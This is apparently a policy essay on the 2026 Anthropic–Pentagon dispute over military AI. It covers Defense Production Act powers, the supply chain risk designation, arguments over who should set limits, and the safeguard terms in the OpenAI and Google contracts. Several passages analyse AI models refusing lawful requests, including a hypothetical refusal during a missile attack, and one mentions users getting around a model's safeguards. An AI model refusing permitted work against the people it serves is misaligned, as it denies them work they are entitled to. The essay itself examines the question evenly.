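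The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, gives the president broad authority to direct private industry for national defence. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes the powers in the Act's first title. The president can put the government's orders ahead of other customers' orders, which agencies do regularly. He can also require companies to accept contracts, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary. Courts have rarely had to interpret the last two powers.

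The government could have issued two kinds of order. One would have demanded the existing Claude without the contractual limits. The government would have argued that this was the same product on different terms, while Anthropic would have replied that the limits were part of the product and that it sold Claude to nobody without them. Under the Act's regulations, a company may reject a priority order from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The allocation power is much broader, and Rozenshtein thought its wording arguably favoured the government.

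An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain work would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, has argued that Congress would have to say clearly that a company must make something it does not ordinarily supply. But some agencies have read the Act more broadly, and its definition of services includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compares such an order with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge refused the request in one of those cases, but the FBI had relied on a weaker statute, so the comparison only partly helps Anthropic. Forced retraining would also have raised the unsettled question of whether a company's choices in training a model are protected speech.

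The first order would have changed little immediately on the classified networks, because the Department already had its copies of Claude and lacked only permission to use them for the two excluded purposes. The order would have mattered more for later models, which Anthropic might otherwise have declined to deliver.

Neither argument appears to have reached a court. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the idea by 27 February in favour of the designation and a government-wide ban. The California court's order of August 2026 mentions the Act only as a threat. When Rozenshtein wrote, the Act's most recent extension ran through September 2026.

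### A contract term or a change to the model

News reports often treated the two possible demands as one. The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential* described the ultimatum as a demand that Anthropic design a Claude model for any lawful military purpose. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic imposed its two limits through both its contracts and safeguards in the model.

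Both sides encouraged confusion between contract terms and technical restrictions. Hegseth's memorandum called for "models" free from usage policy constraints, although such constraints are in contracts. In his statement, Amodei called the two exceptions "safeguards", a word that usually means technical measures.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Department demanded that Anthropic remove its usage restrictions and accept a new contractual provision. The court's finding that the existing limits were purely contractual is better evidence than Fortune's description, because it rests on sworn statements that the government did not contest. Fortune may still be partly right, since Claude's general training could lead it to decline some of the same work. Anthropic says it never trained or tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, which is different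 from training it to refuse such work.

The senior official who spoke to Axios about grey areas also had a concern about the model itself, that Claude might "unexpectedly block certain applications". Agreeing to "any lawful use" would not have prevented that. The court record does not suggest that refusals were a serious problem for the Department. According to that record, outside the talks over usage restrictions, Anthropic had received only positive feedback from its government customers about Claude's performance.

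OpenAI had accepted the clause but, by Albergotti's account, kept its standard guardrails. Anthropic, by contrast, had already trained Claude Gov to refuse less but would not permit every lawful use.

### From the President's post to the designation

On 26 February, the day before the deadline, Amodei said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede" to the demand. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline passed, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He allowed agencies such as the Department six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was not helpful during that period.

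At 5:14 p.m., Hegseth also posted on social media that the Department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose." He accused the company of trying to seize veto power over military operations. He directed the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. Anthropic would still serve the Department for up to six months. The company's complaint cites a Wall Street Journal report that within hours the military used Claude in a major air attack on Iran.

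Civilian agencies with no evident stake in autonomous weapons also cut off Claude. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform that day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. The Treasury and other agencies followed the next week. OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on the day of the two posts.

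The Department wrote down its reasons only afterwards, in a four-page memorandum of 2 March. In it, Michael wrote that a "potentially manageable" business negotiation with Anthropic had become an unacceptable national security threat during the talks. He wrote that the risk rose when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it asked for an approval role, became hostile in the press and questioned the use of its technology. He also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, a claim the Department later abandoned. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

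The talks were still under way, however. On the morning of 4 March, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." At 8:48 that evening, Anthropic received Hegseth's letter informing it of the designation.

The letter was narrower than Hegseth's post. It barred Anthropic from supplying products or services, directly or through another contractor, for purchases involving national security systems, but it did not forbid defence contractors from doing other business with the company. Hegseth sent a second letter with it, under a separate statute on supply chain risk. Anthropic sued over the first letter in California on 9 March, but only the federal appeals court in Washington can review a designation under the statute used in the second, so the dispute went before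 two courts.

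## The arguments over who should decide

The two sides disagreed about whether a company could sell the military a model and keep some lawful uses off limits. They disagreed less about military command than their public statements suggested. On 26 February, Amodei wrote that the Department of Defense, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it may choose its contractors. By his account, the Department had already threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems if the company kept its limits, so neither side disputed that the Department could buy elsewhere.

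The Department argued that the customer should decide, within the law, while Anthropic argued that a vendor may set limits on its own product. Several lawyers and policy analysts who followed the dispute thought Congress should write the rules instead.

The main speakers had interests of their own. Michael, who negotiated for the Department, owned shares in Anthropic's competitor xAI and made $24 million selling them, according to IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*. The Department says he followed the rules. Hegseth was defending his own memorandum. Anthropic lost government business by refusing, and its share prospectus lists the dispute as a business risk, as the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg's *Президентът на Anthropic атакува OpenAI заради сделка с Пентагона* reported. But the refusal also brought in customers. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that a boycott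 of OpenAI helped push Claude to the top of the App Store. These interests are a reason to be careful with each man's account of private meetings, but they matter less for the arguments, which anyone can check.

### The case for the customer

The Department's main argument is that decisions about the use of force should be made by people who answer to voters. Voters can remove the president, who commands the armed forces, but not the chief executive of a software company. If a vendor's terms rule out a mission, someone who will never have to answer for the result has made part of a military decision. In his post of 27 February, which *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* reproduces, Hegseth reserved such authority for "the Commander-in-Chief and the American people alone". According to Lawfare, Michael called Anthropic's position "undemocratic" and said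 that Congress passes laws, the president signs them and agencies comply, and that no company should add its own policies on top.

One critic of the Department accepts much of this. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor who used to work at the Justice Department, says it is easy to side with Anthropic against this administration. He then imagines a different president in 2029 and an xAI that refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. He thinks that president should be able to stop using xAI. The example is a good test for anyone who favors vendor limits because they like this vendor. But it only justifies changing suppliers, not forcing xAI to do the work or punishing it for declining, and Hegseth threatened Anthropic with both.

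Anthropic's defenders can also reply that an elected government had accepted its limits. A former Trump administration official, who was not involved in the deal, said in The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* that the administration expanded Anthropic's contract in the summer of 2025 and kept both restrictions. Michael blames officials of the previous administration, who he says were "asleep at the wheel" when they signed the first agreements (Pirate Wires, 2026). A limit that two administrations agreed to is hard to describe as a seizure of power, although a government may change its mind, and an official who finds bad terms in a contract should try to renegotiate them.

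Secrecy also weakens the argument from accountability, because voters can't punish a use of AI that they never hear about. The Department could correctly answer that voters don't see a vendor's classified contract terms either, so secrecy weakens both the Department's and the vendor's claims to decide.

The Department's next premise is that the law already sets the limits. An official pointed out to Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, that the Department must obey American law regardless of Anthropic's usage policy. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) raises a puzzle about this premise. On this view, mass surveillance is unlawful, and autonomous weapons would currently do so little to spare civilians that using them would probably violate international law. If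 so, "any lawful purpose" arguably excludes both uses already, and it isn't obvious what there was to fight about.

The two sides were partly fighting over who would interpret the limits on use. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, writes that under "any lawful use" the government is the first, and often the only, party to decide what the term allows at the moment of use. An express ban would have let Anthropic argue from contract language it had helped write. This helps explain why Anthropic wanted the exceptions even if they duplicated the law, and why the Department resisted them even though it said it had no interest in either use.

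The law also restricts weapons less than the Department's premise suggests. An opinion article in DefenseScoop (2026) points out that American policy relies mostly on the Department's own guidance, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", rather than on limits set by Congress. The Department wrote that standard, applies it and can presumably revise it. International law still binds the Department, but reasonable lawyers could disagree for a long time about what that law requires of a particular weapon.

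Michael's most emotive argument is that a refusal in the middle of an operation could kill people. He told Pirate Wires that Anthropic had implied it might pull its software or add a guardrail if it disliked a use, and said on a podcast that he needed a partner who wouldn't "wig out in the middle" (WTOP News, *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic denies making that threat. More importantly, it could not have carried it out, because it had no access to the copies of Claude on the Department's networks. The danger Michael describes is more realistic with a vendor that runs its own classifiers, as OpenAI says it does under the agreement it reached with the Department that same week.

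He has a better argument about planning. He told Anthropic that he could not know every exception a department of three million people would need. In comments carried by SecurityWeek, he said he couldn't predict all the uses of AI over the next 20 years. A military that builds its procedures around a tool needs to know the tool will be available for missions nobody has thought of yet. Each new exception also takes time to negotiate, and an adversary can act in the meantime.

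How much this counts against Anthropic depends on which terms one means. Michael says he found 25 pages of restrictions when he took over the Department's AI work in August 2025, including a ban on planning strikes with missiles or bombs. Few people would defend a ban like that in a contract with an army. By the winter, though, Anthropic was asking to keep only two limits. On 20 November 2026 Michael still told CNBC that Anthropic forbids battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That poorly describes the terms Anthropic had offered the Department. It better describes the terms for weapons makers, because a contractor that buys the commercial Claude remains under the public usage policy.

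### The comparison with other arms suppliers

Semafor's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* reported that the military sees AI as something it buys like any other technology or weapon, and thinks it should decide how to use it. Rozenshtein similarly compares AI to the F-35 fighter, arguing that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the aircraft and then choose its missions.

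The comparison with an aircraft maker supports Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons more than its limit on domestic surveillance. An aircraft maker tells its customers how fast and how high an aircraft can safely fly, and the limit on autonomous weapons is partly a statement of that kind, because it rests on Amodei's doubts about reliability. The limit on domestic surveillance is much closer to choosing missions, because Anthropic objects to the purpose, even though Claude may be very good at assembling records about Americans.

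Even the reliability limit is more restrictive than an aircraft manual, since an air force can exceed a recommended speed at its own risk. The Department could say that it wants Anthropic's warnings but will decide for itself. Amodei answered that his company would not knowingly supply a product that endangers soldiers and civilians. The risk to civilians strengthens his answer, because a general can accept risk for the army, but people living near a target have not agreed to any. Still, governments decide how much risk to civilians is acceptable whenever they buy or use a bomb, and it isn't clear why a software company should make that decision for them here.

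A better reason to reject the comparison is that a model, unlike an F-35, does work that people used to do, such as reading reports, deciding which names belong on a list and choosing the next step in a plan. Analysts and soldiers who do this work can object to an order or report it. If a model replaces many of them, its own refusals may be the only check left. Amodei touched on this when he wrote that autonomous weapons can't be relied on for the critical judgement that professional troops exercise every day.

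But a soldier's duty to refuse an unlawful order comes from public law, and a court-martial can decide whether the soldier was right. A model's refusals come from a company's training choices and vary from one attempt to the next, and no court reviews them. Because a model, unlike an aircraft, can refuse to do things, somebody should decide what a military model will refuse, but this gives the vendor no special claim to make that decision.

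### The case for the vendor

The simplest argument for Anthropic is that a seller may decline to sell for a purpose it objects to. Rozenshtein thinks this settles the matter in principle, since Anthropic can keep its limits, the Department can find another vendor, and neither may force the other into a deal. OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and one of Amodei's fiercest rivals, questioned the Department's threats and suggested that most of the industry shared Anthropic's limits.

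This freedom means little if the government can punish a company for using it. Anthropic called the designation a dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government. Anthropic has an obvious interest, but people with less at stake agreed. Rozenshtein likened the designation to a secondary boycott, with the government pressuring a company's other customers to leave it. He also quoted Dean Ball, the lead drafter of the Trump administration's AI action plan, as saying that "cheaper options are on the table". A letter released by the Office of Senator Markey (2026) called the threats "a chilling abuse of government power".

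Michael's later comments suggest that he sees many ways to deal with uncooperative vendors. In October 2026 he told The Information that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He cited a dispute over a model whose safeguards users had got around. By his account, Anthropic refused to pull the model back and was under export controls within two hours. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, dates those controls to 12 June and their removal to 30 June. The dispute wasn't about military use, and a government may have good reasons to act fast on a dangerous product. But a vendor that reads the interview before negotiating its next defence contract may still hesitate to refuse anything.

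The Department replies that a refusal can damage the military even when the vendor is within its rights. This argument was most persuasive while Claude was the only model used for the military's most sensitive work, since losing the only supplier does more harm than losing one of eight. It weakened over the year as the Department moved its classified work to other vendors.

That same change exposes the main weakness in the case for vendor authority. If the customer can switch vendors, a vendor's limit keeps that vendor out of work it objects to but may not protect anyone else. Rozenshtein writes that the government will get unconstrained AI from another company. In remarks that Tillipman quotes, Altman told his employees that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would effectively offer to do whatever the government wanted.

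More than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to adopt Anthropic's limits, and warned that the Department was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in (Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026)). If the letter had succeeded in uniting the companies, the limits would have held, but a handful of companies would then have had something like the veto that Hegseth complained about. They could not have replied, as a vendor acting alone can, that the Department was free to go elsewhere.

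Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, seems to accept the modest version. According to Vesti.bg, she said the company couldn't control others and could only take a principled position itself, and acknowledged that other companies might reasonably set stricter or looser limits. A vendor who holds this view claims a right to decline some work without claiming to set the rules for the military.

Anthropic also bases its argument on its knowledge of Claude. It trained the model, has watched it fail in tests and can probably judge its weaknesses better than a general can. Harris and Cho treat the limit on weapons as part of a wider debate about what advanced models can do, and note that some studies from outside the company describe limitations and safety risks alongside the strong test results. But the Department knows the mission and Anthropic doesn't. The Department also runs its own evaluations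 and may have to choose between a flawed model and no defence at all. Anthropic's knowledge is therefore a strong reason to require it to warn the Department about the model's weaknesses, but a weaker reason to let it forbid particular uses.

Some critics say Anthropic has no standing to take a moral position. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the company's virtue "selective" because it refuses two military uses while rapidly selling a technology that its chief executive expects to eliminate many entry-level jobs. This criticism may well be fair, but it has no bearing on whether Claude is reliable enough to fire a weapon.

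### Surveillance that is lawful but newly cheap

The vendor's best argument is that AI removes a practical limit on surveillance. Suppose a government lawfully holds a database of millions of messages. Before AI, it could hire people to read a small fraction of them, or search for a dissident's name, a search the dissident could evade by not writing the name. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* points out that a model could read everything, piece together patterns and give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. The law would be the same, but most people would lose the protection that the shortage of readers had given them in practice.

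Rozenshtein says that surveillance law predates any ability to monitor millions of people at once, and that "lawful" now covers much more than it did. Legislators who wrote the existing rules could rely on that limit without mentioning it. Someone could consistently believe that the rules were sensible when Congress passed them and that they permit too much today.

Amodei, who is a party to the dispute, gave the example of data on Americans that he said the government can buy without a warrant. Michael did not deny that such purchases happen, and Pirate Wires reports that the Department uses commercially obtained data to adapt its models and build better intelligence profiles.

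Michael replied that AI companies themselves buy databases and scrape the internet on a huge scale, and he found it absurd that the Department couldn't do the same. The charge of hypocrisy is partly fair, and people may have good reason to worry about both the companies and the Department. But the Department belongs to a government that can detain people, which a company can't do. Michael also said that mass surveillance is the business of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, not the military. That is some reassurance about his own department's intentions, but it doesn't resolve the general argument, because other agencies also want terms that allow any lawful use.

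These arguments don't prove that the vendor has chosen the right restrictions. Rozenshtein, who distrusts the administration, still thinks AI analysis of publicly available information might be exactly what intelligence agencies need to find real threats. How much automated surveillance a society should accept is a hard question about liberty and safety, and knowing how to train a language model doesn't help much in answering it.

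### The case for legislation

Both sides say they respect Congress. Michael objected to policies that go beyond what Congress has passed, and Amodei argued in a February interview published by The Singju Post (2026) that Congress needs to establish guardrails. Much of their dispute is over what should happen until it does. Michael treats the absence of a law as permission, while Amodei treats it as a gap that vendors should fill for now because, as he told CBS News, "we are the ones who see this technology on the front line."

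Supporters of legislation object to letting whoever wins a negotiation set the default. Rozenshtein describes the 2026 talks as haggling between a defence secretary and a startup's chief executive, with no democratic input. *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, attributes the terms to "some men in a room" and says they may not outlast the next political change. A law would bind every vendor and every administration until Congress changed it.

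Tillipman calls the current system "regulation by contract" and explains why it works badly. A contract binds only the parties that signed it, so a limit negotiated with one vendor no longer applies when the government switches to another. Under the ordinary federal rules, a contractor that thinks the government has broken the terms usually has to keep working and seek money later. A ruling on its claim may come months or years after the use it objected to.

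The prototype agreements of July 2025 may give vendors even less recourse, because agreements of this type fall outside the Contract Disputes Act, which gives contractors a procedure for their claims. A vendor then has only the remedies it negotiated. If the military gets the model as part of an integrator's product, the important terms may be in a separate contract between the integrator and the vendor.

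A vendor can threaten to end the contract, but Tillipman thinks this is a poor substitute for rules. Termination withdraws the whole system, including every use the vendor approves of, and by then the objectionable use has happened. It also may not work, and she cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

She is just as worried that the government can also make policy through procurement. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, drafted a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of a contractor's own discretionary policies. A purchasing office would then be setting a rule for how models behave across much of the federal government, without a vote in Congress. Anyone who objects to Anthropic setting policy through its terms of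 sale should probably object to this too.

Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could specify which systems the military may buy, say what vendors must or must not build into them, and require more public reporting. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, wants the executive branch to get congressional approval before it deploys advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. An advantage of his approach is that Congress could judge each deployment when the executive proposes it, instead of having to foresee every use.

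Castro (2026) also favours a role for Congress in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*. He works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which receives some corporate funding. Members of Congress introduced several proposals on military AI in 2026, and Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) examines the safeguards they contain. During the dispute, the senior senators from both parties responsible for defence policy and spending sent a letter asking the two sides to keep talking. CFR notes that the Senate had the power to do much more.

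There are reasons to doubt that Congress should decide. Congress is slow and models change within months, so a law might lock in an outdated standard. Congress could also authorise the surveillance that Amodei fears, and vendors who had asked for democratic rules would then have to decide whether to accept them. Someone in the executive branch would still interpret the statute in secret. Legislatures also sometimes choose not to regulate defence. The European Union's broad AI law, the AI Act, excludes defence entirely, as Constantin points out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026).

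These problems are real, but they don't obviously favour the alternatives. A contract also goes out of date, and the Department interprets "any lawful use" in secret as well. The main advantage of a statute is that the public can read it and vote against the people who passed it.

### A refused summary of location data

Suppose the Department has lawfully bought six months of phone-location records for the residents of an American city. An officer at a nearby base asks a model to summarise where certain people live, when they leave home and whom they meet, and the model refuses.

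The officer might be trying to find out who has been following the base's staff home, or might want to know more about people who protested outside the gate. The two requests could look almost the same to the model, especially if the officer doesn't explain the purpose.

In the Department's view, the officer and the Department's lawyers should decide, and the model should produce the summary if they approve. This works well for the search for stalkers. The lawyers might also stop the search for protesters, since constitutional rights apply whatever the contract says. But nobody outside would know whether the officer had asked the lawyers. The people in the records would be unlikely to find out about the search, so they probably couldn't complain to a court or vote on it. The customer claims authority because it answers to the public, but the public would have almost no way to question this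 decision.

Following Anthropic's view would do more to stop the search for protesters, at least if the model refuses reliably, but it would probably stop some legitimate work too. A vendor that has handed over a copy of its model never sees the request and can't tell the two officers apart. If the refusals became a nuisance, the Department could use another vendor's model, and the residents would be no better protected.

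Congress could require a warrant before an agency buys such records, or before anyone searches them for a particular person. Either rule would apply whichever model the officer used, and even if a human analyst did the work. Legislation looks clearly best in this case because the objection is to what the government does with its citizens' data, and the choice of software hardly matters. Until Congress acts, though, the model's refusal may be the only obstacle, and it could still be worth having even if it is weak.

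### A refused request during a missile attack

The Department's preferred example is missile defence, but the two sides disagree about what was said when they discussed it. In December 2025 Michael asked Amodei what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei said the Department should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this account "patently false" and said every version of the contract language the company had proposed would have allowed missile defence. Michael says 20 people in the room could confirm his account.

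Even as Michael tells it, Anthropic was willing to allow the use. He told Pirate Wires that the company made an exception for a laser defending a sleeping base against a swarm of drones, and was open to his argument about missiles. By February, Amodei was repeating that Claude could automate missile defence. If Michael's account of the exchange is right, Anthropic gave a very bad answer in December. But the answer concerned procedure, and the company had fixed it by the time of the ultimatum.

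Suppose the contract plainly permits missile defence. A missile is 90 seconds away, and the system queries the model about whether an object is a warhead or a decoy. The model refuses because the request resembles others it learned to decline. Neither the vendor nor Congress could review the request in time, so any authority at that moment has to belong to the military. The customer is right about this, and Anthropic says it agrees.

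Even with the authority to decide, though, the Department would have had to find the refusal in tests and get the vendor to train a different model well before the attack for the model to answer.

The case also supports Amodei's concern about reliability. A model that always answers but mistakes a decoy for the warhead would be just as useless as one that refuses, and one that mistakes an airliner for a missile would be far worse. Michael considers automatic interception in space low risk because the only target is something trying to hit the United States. That seems right for space, but less clearly so for a laser at a base near a busy airport, because the risk depends on what else is in the sky and how well the system has been tested.

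Michael said the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy, depending on the risk. Congress could write a similar scale into law, with strict testing for systems that might kill civilians and more freedom for those that only shoot down missiles. Michael's objection to exceptions would apply here too, since legislators can't predict the next 20 years of weapons any better than he can. The law would probably have to describe kinds of risk rather than list every weapon, and Department officials would still decide where each new system belongs.

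## What the agreements of February to May 2026 say about safeguards

Between February and May 2026, the Department of Defense reached agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks. None of the contracts is public in full. OpenAI published several paragraphs of its contract and described other terms in its own words. The only public account of Google's clauses comes from The Information, a technology news site, which cited one unnamed person. For the other six companies, little is public beyond the statement that the use must be lawful.

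These fragments show that OpenAI and Google accepted quite different terms on safeguards. But an unpublished clause in either contract could change what the published ones mean.

### OpenAI's limits on use

OpenAI's post of 28 February names three "red lines". The Department may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system.

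The contract language in the OpenAI post is narrower. The Department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control, or take over other high-stakes decisions that the same rules reserve for a person.

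"Will not" is binding language, but these promises apply only where some other rule requires human control. In a letter to Hegseth on 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote that no law prohibits the Department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The limit on weapons therefore depends mostly on the Department's own policy, chiefly Directive 3000.09, which it can change. If the Department decided that a type of weapon needed no human control, the clause, read literally, would no longer cover it.

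OpenAI says this can't happen, because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". But *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) argues that the contract describes the current directive without making it a term of the agreement, so if the directive changes, the permitted "lawful purposes" change too.

OpenAI's reading is plausible for the testing requirement but much weaker for human control. Its best evidence is that the contract gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, which would be odd to include if the parties meant whichever version was in force. But the date appears in a sentence about testing autonomous systems before deployment. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date.

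The original surveillance clause also relied on existing law. It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and required intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and other authorities. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) notes that the published limits are largely framed in terms of existing law. In Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, raised the same problem as Amodei, that existing law lets the government buy Americans' data and analyse it with AI.

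On 2 March, OpenAI announced an amendment that addresses this by stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Department also understands the limit to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The amendment goes beyond the original text because it appears to forbid something the law allows.

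The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a gap, though, because the Department may gather information about Americans while looking for someone else. Warren asked Hegseth whether the agreements allow such incidental surveillance. The new language also begins with "consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it bans only what the law already bans, although the sentence about purchased data would then have little purpose.

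Hegseth signed the designation of Anthropic the day after the amendment, which is puzzling because Anthropic had spent months asking for a limit on the same kind of surveillance. Warren asked whether the Department had offered other vendors terms, or narrower language, that it had not offered Anthropic. Without the drafts, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic wanted much more than OpenAI got, or whether the talks failed mainly over weapons or for some other reason. OpenAI had negotiated its deal in a few days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called it "rushed", according to Lawfare.

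Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes principles from 8 July in which OpenAI again says its contracts do not allow its technology to be used to direct autonomous weapons. That limit is broader than the one in the clause OpenAI published in February, which allows such use wherever no rule requires human control.

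### OpenAI's control of its safeguards

OpenAI relies at least as much on technical control. It claims "full discretion" over its safeguards and says it does not give the Department "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. It also says it can verify compliance with its limits because it runs the cloud service itself. Its cleared engineers help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers remain "in the loop".

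The company doesn't explain what being in the loop involves. The researchers might approve sensitive uses in advance, read samples of conversations, or respond only when the Department reports a problem. They could hardly read every request from a large military organisation, so the classifiers presumably do most of the checking.

OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only service can't power fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a model on the weapon itself. This argument works well for a drone that has to keep operating when an enemy jams its radio. It is weaker for a system in which a model in a data centre chooses the targets and a weapon elsewhere attacks them. Protection would then have to come from OpenAI's classifiers and staff, or from the clause on human control.

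None of the contract passages OpenAI published mentions OpenAI's discretion over safeguards. The contract may well contain such a clause, but the public has only the company's description. If the contract has no such clause, the Department could argue that a classifier which blocks a lawful request deprives it of a use the contract permits. Lawfare notes that OpenAI also didn't say what type of contract it had signed, and the type affects what either side can do about a breach.

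OpenAI writes that it was and remains unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work, but a draft contract document obtained by The Intercept calls for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI also says that other AI companies have reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. It made this comparison while defending a deal that had angered its employees and customers. The only other company it named was Anthropic, whose original contract it considered weaker than its own.

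### Google's duty to adjust its filters

Google amended an existing contract with the Department on Monday, 27 April, to make its Gemini models available on classified networks. The next day, The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters summary of The Information's report on the deal, which Reuters could not verify. Google's public-sector division confirmed the amendment, and a source confirmed the "all lawful use" standard in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The details of the other clauses come only from The Information's report.

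According to that account, the Department may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that Gemini is not meant for, and "should not be used for", mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons (choosing targets included) "without appropriate human oversight and control". The agreement gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

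Suppose the Department wants Gemini to choose targets for a drone attack, with an officer taking a few seconds to approve each one. Google objects that a few seconds isn't appropriate oversight. The Department answers that it considers the oversight appropriate and the attack lawful, and that Google has no veto. If a filter blocks the request, Google has to help adjust it if the Department asks. The contract includes Google's view of proper use, but the other clauses leave Google little power to enforce that view.

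The denial of a veto matters much more because Google's reported terms also require it to adjust filters at the customer's request. Amodei also accepted that the Department makes military decisions. A vendor can have no say in operations and still sell a product with fixed safeguards, just as a carmaker can limit a car's top speed without choosing where anyone drives.

Lawyers usually write "shall" or "will" for a contractual duty and "should" for something closer to a recommendation. Experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said that Google's language puts no enforceable obligation on the Department. Google would probably struggle to win a claim that the Department had broken a promise. A Department lawyer could still cite the language when advising against a use, and a court might consider it when interpreting an ambiguous clause.

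It is also unclear what the words about human oversight apply to. If they apply only to weapons, the parties agreed that Gemini should not carry out domestic mass surveillance at all. If they apply to both subjects, the parties agreed that such surveillance is acceptable with enough human oversight. A Google spokesperson's statement to Axios has the same ambiguity.

Unlike OpenAI's agreement, Google's mentions target selection, but OpenAI's narrower limits are worded more firmly. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI who compared the two agreements for Nolan, found that OpenAI seemed to have a contractual guarantee against some domestic surveillance and that Google did not. He understood the clause on filters to mean that Google must remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. He also warned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that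 other provisions might undermine its assurances. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

Bullock's reading is the natural one, but the press accounts paraphrase the duty to adjust filters instead of quoting it. The full clause might let Google test a change first, ask why the Department wants it, or refuse one that would make the model less reliable. It might also require Google to retrain the model, a much greater concession than changing a filter.

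### xAI and the agreements of 1 May

xAI reached its agreement for classified systems in February, shortly before OpenAI, and also accepted "all lawful use". The company hasn't published its terms. It had already removed some restrictions from its model for the unclassified GenAI.mil platform, which suggests that it gave the Department at least as much freedom on classified work, but doesn't prove it.

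On 1 May, the Department announced agreements with SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. It added Oracle later that day, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Department of War's updated release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, says the companies will provide their technology for "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. It does not mention limits on surveillance or weapons, who controls the safeguards, or whether a vendor may object to a use.

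Nolan reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to those of OpenAI and xAI. The terms are similar in their general permission, but this does not mean that all these companies also accepted Google's clause on filters. In its press release, Oracle (2026) says only that the Department will use its technology "for lawful use".

OpenAI and Google are also on the May list, although both already had agreements. Even a senator could learn little about the agreements from the public record. Warren had to ask whether OpenAI's terms on 1 May were the same as those of 28 February, and how xAI's February terms differed from the ones announced in May. She also asked for the full text of every agreement, including changes proposed during the talks, and requested answers by 20 July.

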